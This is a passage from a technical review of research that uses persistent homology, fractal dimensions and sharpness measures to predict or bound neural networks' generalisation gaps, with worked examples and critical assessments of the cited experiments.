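Activations depend on the data as well as the weights, so they might carry information about generalisation that the weights alone do not. In *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set* (2020), Corneanu, Escalera and Martinez treated neurons with strongly correlated activations as close together, applied persistent homology, and predicted the generalisation gap with a linear formula. In *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022), Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues set out to improve this method, which they said could not handle large networks and had been tried with only a few ways of summarising the barcodes.

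Their distance between two neurons is

1 − |correlation of their activations over the training images|.

The distance between two neurons is 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation, so it is 0 if they always rise and fall together or always move in opposite directions. Suppose neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.9, B and C of −0.5, and A and C of −0.4. The distances are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. As the scale grows, A and B merge at 0.1 and C joins them at 0.5. The average scale of these merges is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

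A loop needs at least four neurons. If four neurons form a ring where neighbours have a correlation of 0.6 and opposite neurons have a correlation of 0.3, the loop appears at scale 0.4 and disappears at 0.7.

Ballester and colleagues interpret late disappearances as a sign of good generalisation. If pieces join late, the neurons are weakly correlated, so they have probably learned many different features. They expect a network with more varied features to have a smaller generalisation gap. However, networks that memorise random labels could also have varied features, so this argument is a plausible guess.

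Computing the loops for a whole network would take far too long, so Ballester and colleagues used 2,000 training images and 3,000 neurons per network, which is less than 1% of the neurons in many modern networks. They favoured neurons that often had the largest activation for an image, repeated the sampling 20 times and combined the results.

They tested the method on two families of networks from the 2020 competition on predicting generalisation, one of 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and one of 54 trained on SVHN. They split each family in half at random, fitted a linear formula for the gap to one half and predicted the gaps in the other, then swapped the halves. They repeated this for five different splits. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the average gap for every network, and negative for anything worse than that.

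The table compares their best summaries with linear formulas based on the three winning entries of the competition.

| Predictor | R² on CIFAR-10 | R² on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness of the classes' activations (Davies–Bouldin index) | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Robustness to altered images | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Graph built from hidden representations | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Persistent homology of correlations | 0.56 | 0.93 |

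The topological predictor came second on both datasets. The best summaries were simply the averages and standard deviations of the scales at which pieces and loops appear and disappear. Adding the squares of these numbers helped on CIFAR-10. Summaries that emphasise the longest bars did worse, so short bars, usually treated as sampling noise, seem to matter here.

The comparison favours the topological method in two ways. Each competition entry gives one number per network, while the best topological formula for CIFAR-10 uses up to sixteen. Ballester and colleagues also tried eleven sets of summaries, each with pieces, with loops and with both, and reported the best of these 33 versions according to the same test scores that appear in the table. Some of the method's advantage could therefore be due to lucky selection.

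### Predicting the gap and explaining it

Ballester and colleagues fit their regressions to networks whose gaps are already known, so someone must first train dozens of similar networks and measure their errors on a test set. The formula can then estimate the gap of another network from the same family without testing it. This could save labelled data when a company trains many variants of one model, but it doesn't help with a single new network.

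A good fit also doesn't explain the gap, because the formula may rely on something else that varies within the family. Depth is the most obvious candidate. In both families, the networks formed separate clusters according to their number of convolutional layers or blocks, and depth strongly influenced the gap, so a summary that only revealed depth would score well. Ballester and colleagues found that among networks of equal depth, later and more uniform disappearances went with a smaller gap. However, they did not report how well depth alone would predict the gap, so we can't tell how much the topology adds.

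Nobody seems to have tried the harder test of applying these formulas to a different architecture or dataset. Ballester and colleagues fitted and tested a separate formula within each family. The best version used loops alone on SVHN, and both pieces and loops, with squared terms, on CIFAR-10, so a formula fitted on one dataset would probably not work well on the other. Even though the researchers fitted a new formula to each family, the R² of the competition's winning index fell from 0.95 on SVHN to below zero on CIFAR-10.

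Ballester and colleagues suggest adding a penalty during training that makes pieces and loops disappear later and more uniformly. This would test whether the topology causes a small gap, but they did not try it.

### Loops and memorised labels

Two papers from 2026 examine loops in the activations to distinguish memorising from generalising, and they associate loops with opposite behaviours.

In *Measuring Memory and Generalization as Separable Geometric Channels*, Zhang, Liu and Wang (2026) trained image networks on data in which typically 30% to 60% of the labels were wrong. They then counted loops in the activations for test images, separating loops within one class from those that connect different classes.

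Their experiments went beyond correlation by controlling what the network memorised. When they trained a network from the start without the wrongly labelled examples, it memorised almost none of them (0.4%) and reached about 91% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 96% on SVHN. When they then added those examples to the training, the number of loops between classes increased in all three runs, from 90 to 221, from 91 to 254 and from 111 to 219. In a network that had memorised 99.9% of its wrong labels, further training on the correct labels alone reduced this share to 11% and raised test accuracy from 63% to 92%.

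Memorising wrong labels therefore seems to create loops between classes, at least in these networks. But the number of loops adds little to predictions of accuracy. Once Zhang, Liu and Wang accounted for the share of wrong labels that a network had memorised, the number of loops explained only an extra 4.6% of the differences in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and nothing extra on SVHN. They therefore call the loops a signature of memorisation, not an independent predictor of generalisation. In one SVHN run, the number of loops fell from 181 to 81 late in training, while the network went on to memorise nearly all of its wrong labels.

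The number of loops between classes seems to measure how much the classes mix locally. In artificial data, two interleaved crescents gave 31 loops and two crossing shapes gave 34, about the same as well-separated clusters. The count rose only when the centres of the classes moved close together. Counting how often neighbouring points belong to different classes might work equally well, and would be much simpler than using topology.

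Loops within a class were even less informative. Random noise gave about 30 of them, as did trained and untrained networks. In one experiment, the count ranged from 16 to 26 among networks that differed only in how often the researchers tested them during training, which changed the random order of the training examples. The networks' final accuracy varied by only about one percentage point.

In grokking, a network first fits its training examples and only much later begins to do well on new ones. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) reports that long-lasting loops emerge in the activations when this happens, and that in control experiments the loops accompanied generalisation but not memorisation.

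The two results are compatible, because what a loop indicates depends on the task. Hours on a clock form a circle, so a network that adds hours correctly might well arrange them in a loop. There is no similar reason to expect photographs of cats and dogs to form loops that pass through both classes. A count of loops therefore cannot be a general measure of generalisation unless we know what shape the task should have.

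### Weights under random labels

Gogulapati (2026), in *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, analysed the weights by treating each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its incoming weights. He trained 15 networks with five hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST: five with correct labels, five with one fixed set of random labels, and five with new random labels in every epoch. The five networks in each group had different random starts.

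The networks trained on correct labels reached 99.5% accuracy on the training set and 89.4% on the test set, a gap of 10 points. Those trained on fixed random labels reached 67.9% and 10.3%, a gap of 58 points. Those trained on changing labels learned nothing and stayed at 10% on both sets, so their gap was zero.

The next table gives the total length of the loop bars at the end of training, averaged over the five starts, after Gogulapati scaled every neuron's weights to length 1.

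| Hidden layer | Correct labels (gap 10) | Fixed random labels (gap 58) | Changing random labels (gap 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.8 |

In the first three layers, the networks trained on correct labels have the most loops, and those trained on the two kinds of random labels have similar numbers although their generalisation gaps are 58 points apart. The number of loops follows the order of the gaps only in the fourth layer, and three conditions would fall in that order by chance one time in six. Loops in the early layers may reflect whether a network has learned something useful about the images, but this is different from the size of its gap.

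Gogulapati also tested whether topology could identify the type of labels from the first five epochs. A classifier that used topological features was right for 60.0% of the 15 networks, compared with 33.3% for guessing. One that used ordinary quantities, such as the loss, the weight norm and the distances between neurons, was right for 66.7%, and one that used both was right for 60.0%. The difference is one network, so it does not show that the ordinary quantities are better. The topological classifier would also have struggled to find a weak signal, because it had more than a thousand features and only 12 networks to learn from in each round.

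## Can the shape of the training path bound the generalisation gap?

Neural persistence and graphs of correlated neurons describe a trained network, and no theorem links them to its generalisation gap. Since 2020, Umut Şimşekli and several groups of co-authors have proved theorems that link the gap to the training path. The VC bound is vacuous for large networks because it covers every function the architecture can compute, while an optimiser visits only a few thousand settings of the weights near the end of training. They reason that a bound covering only those settings might be small enough to be useful.

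### The path depends on the data

Suppose someone chooses 5,000 weight vectors before seeing any data, and the loss always lies between 0 and 1. With 50,000 training examples, a standard argument (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each vector in turn) gives a gap of at most

√((ln 5,000 + ln 20) / 100,000) ≈ 0.011

for all 5,000 vectors at once, with a probability of 95%. That is about one percentage point, and it doesn't matter whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion.

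This argument fails for a training path, because the optimiser chooses the weights by looking at the training data. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had a gap of 90 points on 50,000 images. A bound for training paths therefore needs a second term that measures how much the path depends on the data. Leroux and colleagues give the common form as

largest gap on the path ≲ √((complexity of the path + dependence on the data + ln(1/ζ)) / n),

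where n is the number of training examples, ζ is the probability that the bound fails, and ≲ means that constants are left out.

The usual measure of dependence between the training data and the path is the total mutual information, I∞. For any set of combinations of data and path, we compare its actual probability with the probability it would have if the path came from an unrelated training run. I∞ is the logarithm of the largest such ratio. If the path is independent of the data, the ratio is always 1 and I∞ is zero. Now suppose that each of 50,000 examples has a random label of 0 or 1, and that every labelling leads to a different path. Each labelling then occurs with its own path 2^50,000 times more often than it would if the path were independent of the data, so I∞ = 50,000 × ln 2 ≈ 34,700, which is large enough to make the bound vacuous.

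### Fractal dimensions of the path

The first measures of a path's complexity came from fractal geometry. In *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020) used the Hausdorff dimension, which extends the ordinary notion of dimension to jagged sets. To find it, we cover the set with small pieces, raise the diameter of each piece to a power s, and add up the results. The dimension is the value of s below which the smallest possible sum grows without limit as the pieces shrink, and above which it falls to zero.

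The standard example is the Cantor set, which is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. After k rounds, 2^k pieces of length 3^(−k) are left, so the sum of the s-th powers of their lengths is (2/3^s)^k. As k grows, this sum stays finite and nonzero only when 3^s = 2, which gives a dimension of ln 2/ln 3 ≈ 0.63.

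Şimşekli and colleagues modelled training as a continuous random process. The weights drift downhill and receive random jolts, because the optimiser estimates the slope from a few examples at a time. The tail index describes how often very large jolts occur. At its maximum of 2, the jolts are Gaussian and very large ones are extremely rare, while a lower index means heavier tails, with more frequent large jolts. In the simplest version of the model, the dimension of the path equals the tail index, even when the network has many weights. The theory therefore predicts that heavier tails go with a smaller generalisation gap, and that the complexity of the path need not grow with the number of parameters.

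To apply this, we have to accept the model of the noise and estimate its tail index. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Birdal, Lou and colleagues, 2021) instead measures the dimension directly from the recorded weights, using the persistent homology dimension. Its definition starts from the lifetime sum of a finite set of points. To compute this sum, we connect the points by a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins them all, then raise each link's length to a power α and add up the results.

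For the points 0, 1 and 3 on a line, the tree has links of length 1 and 2. The lifetime sum is 1 + 2 = 3 for α = 1, and 1 + 4 = 5 for α = 2. The name "lifetime sum" comes from persistent homology, where the bars for these points also end at scales 1 and 2, when pieces merge.

The dimension depends on how the lifetime sum behaves as we take more points from a set. With n evenly spaced points on the interval from 0 to 1, the tree has n − 1 links of length 1/(n − 1), so the lifetime sum is (n − 1)^(1−α), which stays bounded when α is at least 1. With n evenly spaced points on a unit square, the links have length about 1/√n, so the sum scales like n^(1−α/2) and stays bounded only when α is at least 2. The persistent homology dimension is the smallest α for which the sum stays bounded over all finite samples, which is 1 for the interval and 2 for the square. For any bounded set of weight vectors,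 it equals the box-counting dimension, the rate at which the number of small balls needed to cover the set grows as the balls shrink.

### Estimating the dimension from a slope

In these examples the lifetime sum grows like n^(1−α/d), where d is the dimension. If we plot its logarithm against the logarithm of n, the points lie close to a line with slope m = 1 − α/d, so

d ≈ α / (1 − m).

Birdal and colleagues recorded the last 200 steps of training for most of their networks and the last 1,000 for AlexNet. They drew random samples of increasing size from these steps, computed each sample's lifetime sum with α = 1, and fitted a line.

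We can try this on the square. A grid of 10 × 10 points has 99 links of length 1/9, totalling 11. A grid of 100 × 100 points has 9,999 links of length 1/99, totalling 101. The slope is ln(101/11)/ln(100) ≈ 0.48, so the estimate is 1/(1 − 0.48) ≈ 1.93, close to the true value of 2. Birdal and colleagues tested the method on simulated heavy-tailed paths in 128 dimensions, whose true dimension was between 1 and 2. The estimates followed the true values but tended to be slightly too high, and they became steadier as the number of points rose from 100 to 1,500.

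The inequality behind the method limits how fast the lifetime sum can grow, which implies that the dimension is at least α/(1 − m). Bounding the gap requires an upper limit on the dimension, so estimating the dimension from the slope m is a heuristic. A more basic weakness is that an optimiser takes finitely many steps, and any finite set has dimension 0 because the links between its points cannot keep getting shorter. Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, acknowledge this and treat the recorded steps as a sample from an unseen continuous path.

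### A distance based on the loss

The earlier bounds also measure distance in weight space, so they need a Lipschitz condition, which requires that the loss on any example differ between two weight vectors by at most L times the distance between them. For fully connected networks, L typically grows exponentially with depth, which can make the bounds vacuous. Distance in weight space can also be misleading, because rescaling a ReLU neuron can move the weight vector a long way without changing the function.

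Dupuis and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing losses instead of weights. They define the distance between two weight vectors as the absolute difference between their losses on a training example, averaged over all the training examples. If one vector gives losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 on three examples and the other gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the distance is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.13. Two rescaled versions of the same network are at distance 0.

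The proof covers the path with small balls in this distance. Within a ball, the average training loss changes by at most the radius, but the error on unseen data could change by more, because the distance depends only on training examples. Dupuis and colleagues therefore cut the path into about √n slices, so that the error on unseen data is nearly constant within each slice, and cover each slice separately. This removes the Lipschitz condition, but the data-dependence term becomes more complicated, because the data now influence both the path and the distance. They recover the simpler I∞ by assuming that removing one example hardly moves the centres of the balls, but the bound may then shrink more slowly as n grows.

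Computing this distance requires the loss on every training example at every recorded step, but in their experiments, using 40% of the examples gave almost the same dimension. The loss also has to vary continuously, because if it can only be 0 or 1, there are finitely many possible lists of losses and the dimension is again 0. So they used cross-entropy, the smooth loss that training minimises.

### Lifetime sums and magnitude for finitely many steps

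Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, solved the problem of finite paths by putting the lifetime sum itself into the bound, instead of the dimension estimated from it. For a loss between 0 and 1, the largest gap on the path is, with probability at least 1 − ζ, at most

2√(2 ln(1 + K·E)/n) + 2/√n + 3√((I∞ + ln(1/ζ))/(2n)),

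where E is the lifetime sum for a power α between 0 and 1, and K = 2(2L√n)^α. With the loss-based distance, L is 1. The theorem holds for any number of training examples and any number of steps, and it also covers optimisers such as Adam, which adapts its step size to each weight.

Their second measure is based on magnitude, which the mathematician Tom Leinster introduced as the effective number of distinct points in a set. Each point b gets a number β(b), chosen so that for every point a, the sum over all b of e^(−distance from a to b) × β(b) equals 1. The magnitude is the sum of these numbers. For two points at distance t, symmetry gives β(1 + e^(−t)) = 1, so the magnitude is

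2 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two points at distance 0.1 have magnitude 1.05, so they count as little more than one point. At distance 5, their magnitude is 1.99. The points 0, 1 and 3 have magnitude 2.22. We can multiply all distances by a scale s before calculating the magnitude, and a larger s separates the points more clearly.

Some points can receive a negative number. Take the six corners of an octahedron, each at distance 1 from the centre, and add the centre itself. Each corner gets 0.49 and the centre gets −0.08, because the corners already account for more than their share there. Positive magnitude leaves out the negative numbers, which gives 2.93 here instead of 2.85. Andreeva and colleagues proved that it limits the Rademacher complexity of the path, which ordinary magnitude is not known to do at moderate scales. The corresponding bound on the gap, again for a loss between 0 and 1, is

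(2/s) × ln(positive magnitude at scale L·s) + s/n + the same data-dependence term.

*Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the lifetime-sum bound to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

### How much can the complexity term contribute?

Andreeva and colleagues' experiments use 5,000 recorded steps, so we can work out the largest possible contribution from the shape of such a path. A simpler version of their theorem, which Leroux and colleagues also list, replaces ln(1 + K·E) with the logarithm of the number of small balls needed to cover the path. However small the balls are, 5,000 points never need more than 5,000 of them. With 50,000 training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the complexity term is therefore at most

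2√(2 ln 5,000 / 50,000) ≈ 0.037.

Positive magnitude gives the same figure if we count every step as a separate point and choose the best scale. Recording ten times as many steps raises the figure only to 0.042.

The data-dependence term must therefore account for any gap beyond 3.7 percentage points. For the 14-point gap of Zhang and colleagues' network trained on true labels, I∞ must be at least 115 (with ζ = 5%), and for the 90-point gap after training on random labels, it must be more than 8,000. The complexity term cannot explain the difference between these two networks, because it is at most 3.7 points for both. If the path contains only one weight vector, the complexity term is zero, but that vector can have any gap.

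The lifetime sum also has little effect on the bound that contains it. With the loss-based distance and α = 1, K is 894. Raising the lifetime sum from 0.1 to 10 raises the first two terms of the bound only from 0.036 to 0.047, because the sum appears inside a logarithm and a square root. The value of 0.047 is worse than the one we get by counting steps.

Nobody can compute the remaining term, the mutual information between the dataset and the training path, for a real network. Andreeva and colleagues know of no method for estimating it in a space with so many dimensions. Leroux and colleagues add that it can be controlled for Langevin dynamics, an idealised training process with Gaussian noise, but that no usable limit on it is known for the optimisers people use. Andreeva and colleagues say their main aim is to show that their topological measures correlate with the gap, not to calculate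 the gap. These bounds therefore motivate the topological measures but don't explain why one network has a larger gap than another.

### Replacing the data-dependence term with stability

In *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) replace the mutual information, which they note can be infinite, with random set stability. Suppose we swap J of the n training examples for new ones and train again with the same random choices. For whichever weight vector we pick on the first path, the second path must contain one that gives nearly the same loss on every example. The average difference must be at most J × β_n, where β_n is the stability parameter.

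Their central inequality, which holds on average over training sets, is

expected largest gap ≤ 2 × (Rademacher complexity of the path on J fresh examples) + 2Jβ_n.

We can choose J freely. A small J makes the second term small, but it makes the first term large because the path can match random labels more easily on a few fresh examples. If the path is a single weight vector, J = 1 gives the classical bound for stable algorithms. If the set of weights doesn't depend on the data, β_n is 0, and J = n gives the classical uniform bound.

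With this inequality, the lifetime-sum bound for a loss between 0 and 1 becomes

β_n^(1/3) × (4 + 2 × the average of √(2 ln(1 + K·E))).

If β_n shrinks like 1/n, this bound shrinks like n^(−1/3), more slowly than the n^(−1/2) of the earlier bounds. It also uses distances in weight space, so it again needs the Lipschitz condition, but only on the training path.

Tuci and colleagues then calculated a complete bound for two trained networks: a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and GraphSAGE, a network for graph data. They trained each network until it converged, then for 500 more steps with various learning rates and batch sizes. The table gives their results for batches of 64.

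| Network | Learning rate | Estimated β_n | Largest gap (%) | Bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.0001 | 0.000472 | 10.24 | 104.43 |
| Vision transformer | 0.00001 | 0.000216 | 7.16 | 68.47 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.0001 | 0.000256 | 5.48 | 75.63 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.00001 | 0.000064 | 4.60 | 47.79 |

In six of the eight settings the bound is below 100% and so not vacuous, though it is about ten times the true gap. It ranks the two learning rates correctly for each network, but it does not rank settings correctly across networks, because GraphSAGE at the higher learning rate has a larger bound but a smaller gap than the vision transformer at the lower one.

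These figures contain no topology. The lifetime-sum version needs a Lipschitz constant that is expensive to estimate, so Tuci and colleagues replaced the complexity of the path with a limit that depends only on the number of steps, T:

2√(2 ln T / J) + 2Jβ_n.

The printed bound of 68.47% matches T = 500 and J = 125, which give 0.631 + 0.054. The first term is the same for any path of 500 steps, whether it is tightly clustered or widely spread. J = 125 also seems to be a poor choice, since J = 400 would lower the bound to about 53%.

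For β_n = 0.000216, the factor β_n^(1/3) is 0.06, so the topological bound, which uses the lifetime sum, would be at least 24% even if the weights never moved. With 50,000 examples and a Lipschitz constant of 1, it would rise from 60% to 75% as the lifetime sum rose from 0.1 to 10. It would thus be about as loose as the simple bound, and much looser if the Lipschitz constant were large.

The stability estimates are a more serious weakness. Tuci and colleagues replaced 50 training examples, retrained, and compared the two paths on 500 held-out examples, with five random starts. They call the result optimistic because the definition covers every possible example, not just 500. It may be far too optimistic. The loss in the table is 0 or 1, so if the networks disagree on even one example in one of the five runs, β_n should be at least 1/5 ÷ 50 = 0.004. The published values are 7 to 60 times smaller,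 so they look like averages over the 500 examples. If β_n were 0.004, the formula would give at least 139% for every choice of J.

Proofs of stability do not solve this problem. For smooth, convex losses, which have no separate valleys, the proven β_n can be as large as order T²/n. With 500 steps and 50,000 examples, T²/n is 5. Tuci and colleagues also prove stability for non-convex losses, but only for plain stochastic gradient descent with steps that shrink over time, and they trained their networks with Adam.

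### The sharpness dimension

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces the latest path measure, a dimension calculated from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, which doesn't require a recorded path. The paper starts from an observation about large learning rates. Near a minimum, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum, along a direction with curvature h, by |1 − ηh|, so the distance shrinks if h is below 2/η and grows if h is above it. In practice, the largest curvature often hovers around 2/η or exceeds it while the training loss keeps falling, which researchers call the edge of stability.

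In this regime the weights keep moving within a bounded set, called the attractor, rather than settling at a point. Each training step stretches this set in some directions and shrinks it in others. For a fixed sequence of random batches, the attractor is the set that all starting points would have reached by now if training had begun arbitrarily long ago.

The sharpness dimension compares the stretching with the shrinking:

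1. Take the matrix I − ηH, where H contains the second derivatives of the loss. Its singular values are the factors by which one step stretches or shrinks small distances along different directions.
2. Sort the factors from largest to smallest and take their logarithms. For each position in the list, use the largest value anywhere on the attractor, averaged over the random batches. Call the results λ₁, λ₂, and so on.
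3. Add them up in order for as long as the total is not negative. Let j be the number of terms.
4. The sharpness dimension is j + (λ₁ + … + λ_j)/|λ_(j+1)|.

For example, suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvatures are 25, 2 and 5. The factors are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5, with logarithms 0.405, −0.223 and −0.693. The first two add to 0.182, and adding the third makes the total negative, so j = 2 and the dimension is 2 + 0.182/0.693 ≈ 2.26. One step multiplies areas by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 and volumes by 0.6, so the attractor is too thin to fill three dimensions. If every direction shrinks, the dimension is 0.

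The proof follows a small ball through many steps. The ball becomes an ellipsoid whose axes depend on the λ's, and counting the smaller balls needed to cover the ellipsoid shows that the sharpness dimension is at least the box-counting dimension of the attractor. For a loss between 0 and 1, the largest gap on the attractor is then at most

2Lδ + 2√(4 × dimension × ln(1/δ)/n) + (I∞ + ln(1/ζ))/√n + C/√n,

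for a constant C and any small enough δ. The data-dependence term is still there, though Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues also give a version that uses random set stability.

The dimension is smaller than the number of parameters, but that is a weak guarantee. For 60,000 training images and δ = 0.01, the second term is below 1 only if the dimension is below about 814. Most curvatures in a trained network are close to zero, so most directions shrink very slowly and do little to offset the stretching. With one direction at λ = 0.4 and all the others at −0.001, the dimension is 401. The theorem also assumes a smooth update rule, which ReLU networks do not have.

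### Testing the sharpness dimension

Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues first trained a small ReLU network, with 12,960 weights, on MNIST so that they could calculate all the curvatures exactly. They used five learning rates and five batch sizes. The sharpness dimension had the strongest correlation with the generalisation gap. The lifetime sum had a weak positive correlation, the persistent homology dimension did not track the gap, and the largest curvature alone, λ₁, had a weak negative correlation.

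The sharpness dimension's advantage was smaller in a network with 278,800 weights, where the distribution of curvatures had to be estimated. The persistent homology dimension of the last 5,000 training steps had the highest granulated Kendall coefficient, with the sharpness dimension close behind. The sharpness dimension came first only on the ordinary Kendall coefficient, which increases when a measure tracks the learning rate.

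In their largest test, they trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They used three optimisers: plain stochastic gradient descent, the same with momentum, and AdamW, a variant of Adam. The smoothed estimates of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap. Under AdamW, the largest curvature had a strong negative correlation with the gap, so networks with sharper minima tended to have smaller gaps. The theory doesn't yet cover adaptive optimisers such as AdamW.

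They also followed networks through grokking, the delayed jump in test accuracy. The task was adding two numbers modulo 97, with 40% of all pairs used for training and the rest for testing. They compared each measure with the gap at 100 points during training. The sharpness dimension did about as well as the lifetime sum or better, although it needs only the current weights. The sum of all the curvatures and the largest curvature were less reliable, and each did badly in one of the settings. These correlations come from changes within a run, where a measure can follow the gap just because both change as training goes on.

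The main experiments compare the sharpness dimension with other measures of curvature and of the training path, but not with the weight norm or the ratio of learning rate to batch size. The MNIST tests varied only the learning rate and batch size, the same setting in which Tan and colleagues found these two baselines hard to beat.

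## Do measures of the training path track the gap in experiments?

In the bounds for training paths, a term that nobody can compute for a real network accounts for most of the generalisation gap. The case for path measures therefore depends on experiments, in which researchers train many networks, compute a measure for each, and check whether the measure ranks the networks in the same order as their gaps.

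### The usual experiment

Most of these papers follow a design that Dupuis and colleagues used in 2023:

1. Train a network with plain stochastic gradient descent until it fits the training data. For image classifiers, this means 100% training accuracy.
2. Continue for 5,000 more steps and record the weights after each one.
3. Compute the measure from the recorded weights, with either the ordinary (Euclidean) distance or the loss-based one.
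4. Repeat for six learning rates and six batch sizes, then compare the ranking of the 36 networks with the ranking of their gaps.

For images, the learning rate ranges from 0.005 to 0.1 and the batch size from 32 to 256, so their ratio varies by a factor of 160. The architecture, data and optimiser stay the same. The networks have no dropout, weight decay or batch normalisation, to stay close to the theory's assumptions.

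### Early results for the dimension

Birdal and colleagues reported the first positive results in 2021, using 200 or 1,000 recorded training steps. Networks with a lower persistent homology dimension had higher test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, Kendall's τ between the dimension and the gap was 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 at three batch sizes. Only the learning rate varies at a fixed batch size, so any quantity that closely followed the learning rate could have correlated with the gap as strongly. The pattern also held for the adaptive optimisers Adam and RMSprop.

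Dupuis and colleagues obtained granulated Kendall coefficients between 0.62 and 0.90 with the loss-based distance. The coefficients were lower with the Euclidean distance, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a lot. The correlation was weakest at the highest learning rates and smallest batch sizes. They suspect that noisier training makes the path more intricate, so 5,000 points are too few for a good estimate.

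### The dimension as a training penalty

Birdal and colleagues also tried to lower the dimension during training. Their estimate of it comes from a line fitted to lifetime sums, so it has a gradient, and they added it to the usual loss with a weight of 1. At each step they computed the estimate from a sliding window of recent weight vectors, for example the latest 50, and used its gradient to update the current one.

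Tests of the penalty used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, with ten runs at each of several learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01. The penalty raised test accuracy, and the difference was statistically significant at every learning rate except 0.01. The gains were largest at the learning rates where ordinary training worked badly.

This experiment changes the measure instead of observing it, so it could in principle show that a lower dimension causes better generalisation. But when a network has not converged, anything that helps it fit the training data can raise its test accuracy, even if its gap stays the same or grows. Birdal and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The evidence would be more convincing if the penalty also helped networks that already fit their training data.

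### A replication with simple baselines

In 2024, Tan and colleagues repeated the grid experiments of Dupuis and colleagues, adding the weight norm and the ratio of learning rate to batch size as baselines. The table shows granulated Kendall coefficients with the generalisation gap.

| Network and data | Loss-based dimension, Dupuis | Loss-based dimension, Tan | Euclidean dimension, Tan | Weight norm | Learning rate / batch size |
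|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.73 | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.83 | −0.91 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | −0.07 | 0.85 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

The first four rows agree well with the original results. On MNIST, the dimension is about as good as the baselines by this coefficient, although the ordinary τ for seven layers is stronger for the weight norm (−0.88) than for the loss-based dimension (0.71). An advantage of the dimension is that theory predicts the direction of the relationship. A larger dimension should go with a larger gap, whereas the sign for the weight norm changes between house prices and images.

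On AlexNet, the loss-based dimension no longer correlated with the gap, and its ordinary τ fell from 0.78 to −0.14. Several networks trained with high learning rates had a very high dimension but a small gap. All of them reached 100% training accuracy, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why these networks appeared in their experiment but not in the earlier one. Both AlexNet results come from a single random start per setting.

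A separate check suggests that the loss-based dimension estimate for AlexNet is noisy. Tan and colleagues extended training from 5,000 to 15,000 steps, with ten random starts, and compared estimates from the first and last 5,000 steps. The loss-based estimates changed by about 2.5% on average, but the two rankings of the networks barely agreed (τ = 0.11, compared with 0.78 for the Euclidean dimension). Small differences in the loss-based dimension are therefore unreliable here, but this noise does not explain the very high values.

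### Removing the effect of the learning rate

The learning rate alone might produce the correlations, because it affects both the gap and how the recorded steps spread out. Tan and colleagues therefore took networks with the same batch size, predicted the dimension and the gap from the learning rate, and correlated what the predictions left unexplained. If the learning rate alone explains the correlations, this partial correlation should be close to zero.

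For the five-layer network on MNIST, the Euclidean dimension had a significant partial correlation at only one of the six batch sizes. The loss-based dimension did better on MNIST, with a significant positive partial correlation in nine of twelve cases (two networks at six batch sizes each). On house prices, its partial correlation was significant in eight of twelve cases but negative in seven of those, so a larger dimension usually went with a smaller gap once the learning rate was accounted for, contrary to the theory. Tan and colleagues suggest that the loss-based dimension may be the better measure because the learning rate explains its correlation in fewer cases, but the negative correlations on house prices count against this.

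They also ran a stricter test, based on conditional mutual information, which compares only networks that have the same learning rate and batch size and differ only in their random start. The test shuffles the dimensions among these networks many times and checks whether the real pairing of dimension and gap carries more information than the shuffled pairings. On MNIST, 20 of 24 tests found no significant link. On house prices, 20 of 24 found a significant link, but the test ignores the link's direction, and the partial correlations there were mostly negative.

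The MNIST result is weaker evidence than it may look. Each setting has only ten networks, and their gaps probably differ very little, so even a good measure could fail to show a link. A more informative test would compare networks that share a learning rate and batch size but differ in more than their random start.

### Networks that first learned random labels

Such a test is possible if we deliberately train some networks to generalise badly. Tan and colleagues first trained a network on random labels until it fitted them, then trained it on the true labels from those weights. The network again fits its training data but has a larger generalisation gap than one that starts from random weights. All the networks had a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128, so neither setting could create a spurious correlation, and their ratio could not distinguish networks that generalise well from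 those that generalise badly.

For a five-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both versions of the dimension were lower when the gap was larger. For AlexNet, both were higher, as expected. Tan and colleagues found no pattern that explains when the dimension tracks the gap.

### Wider networks

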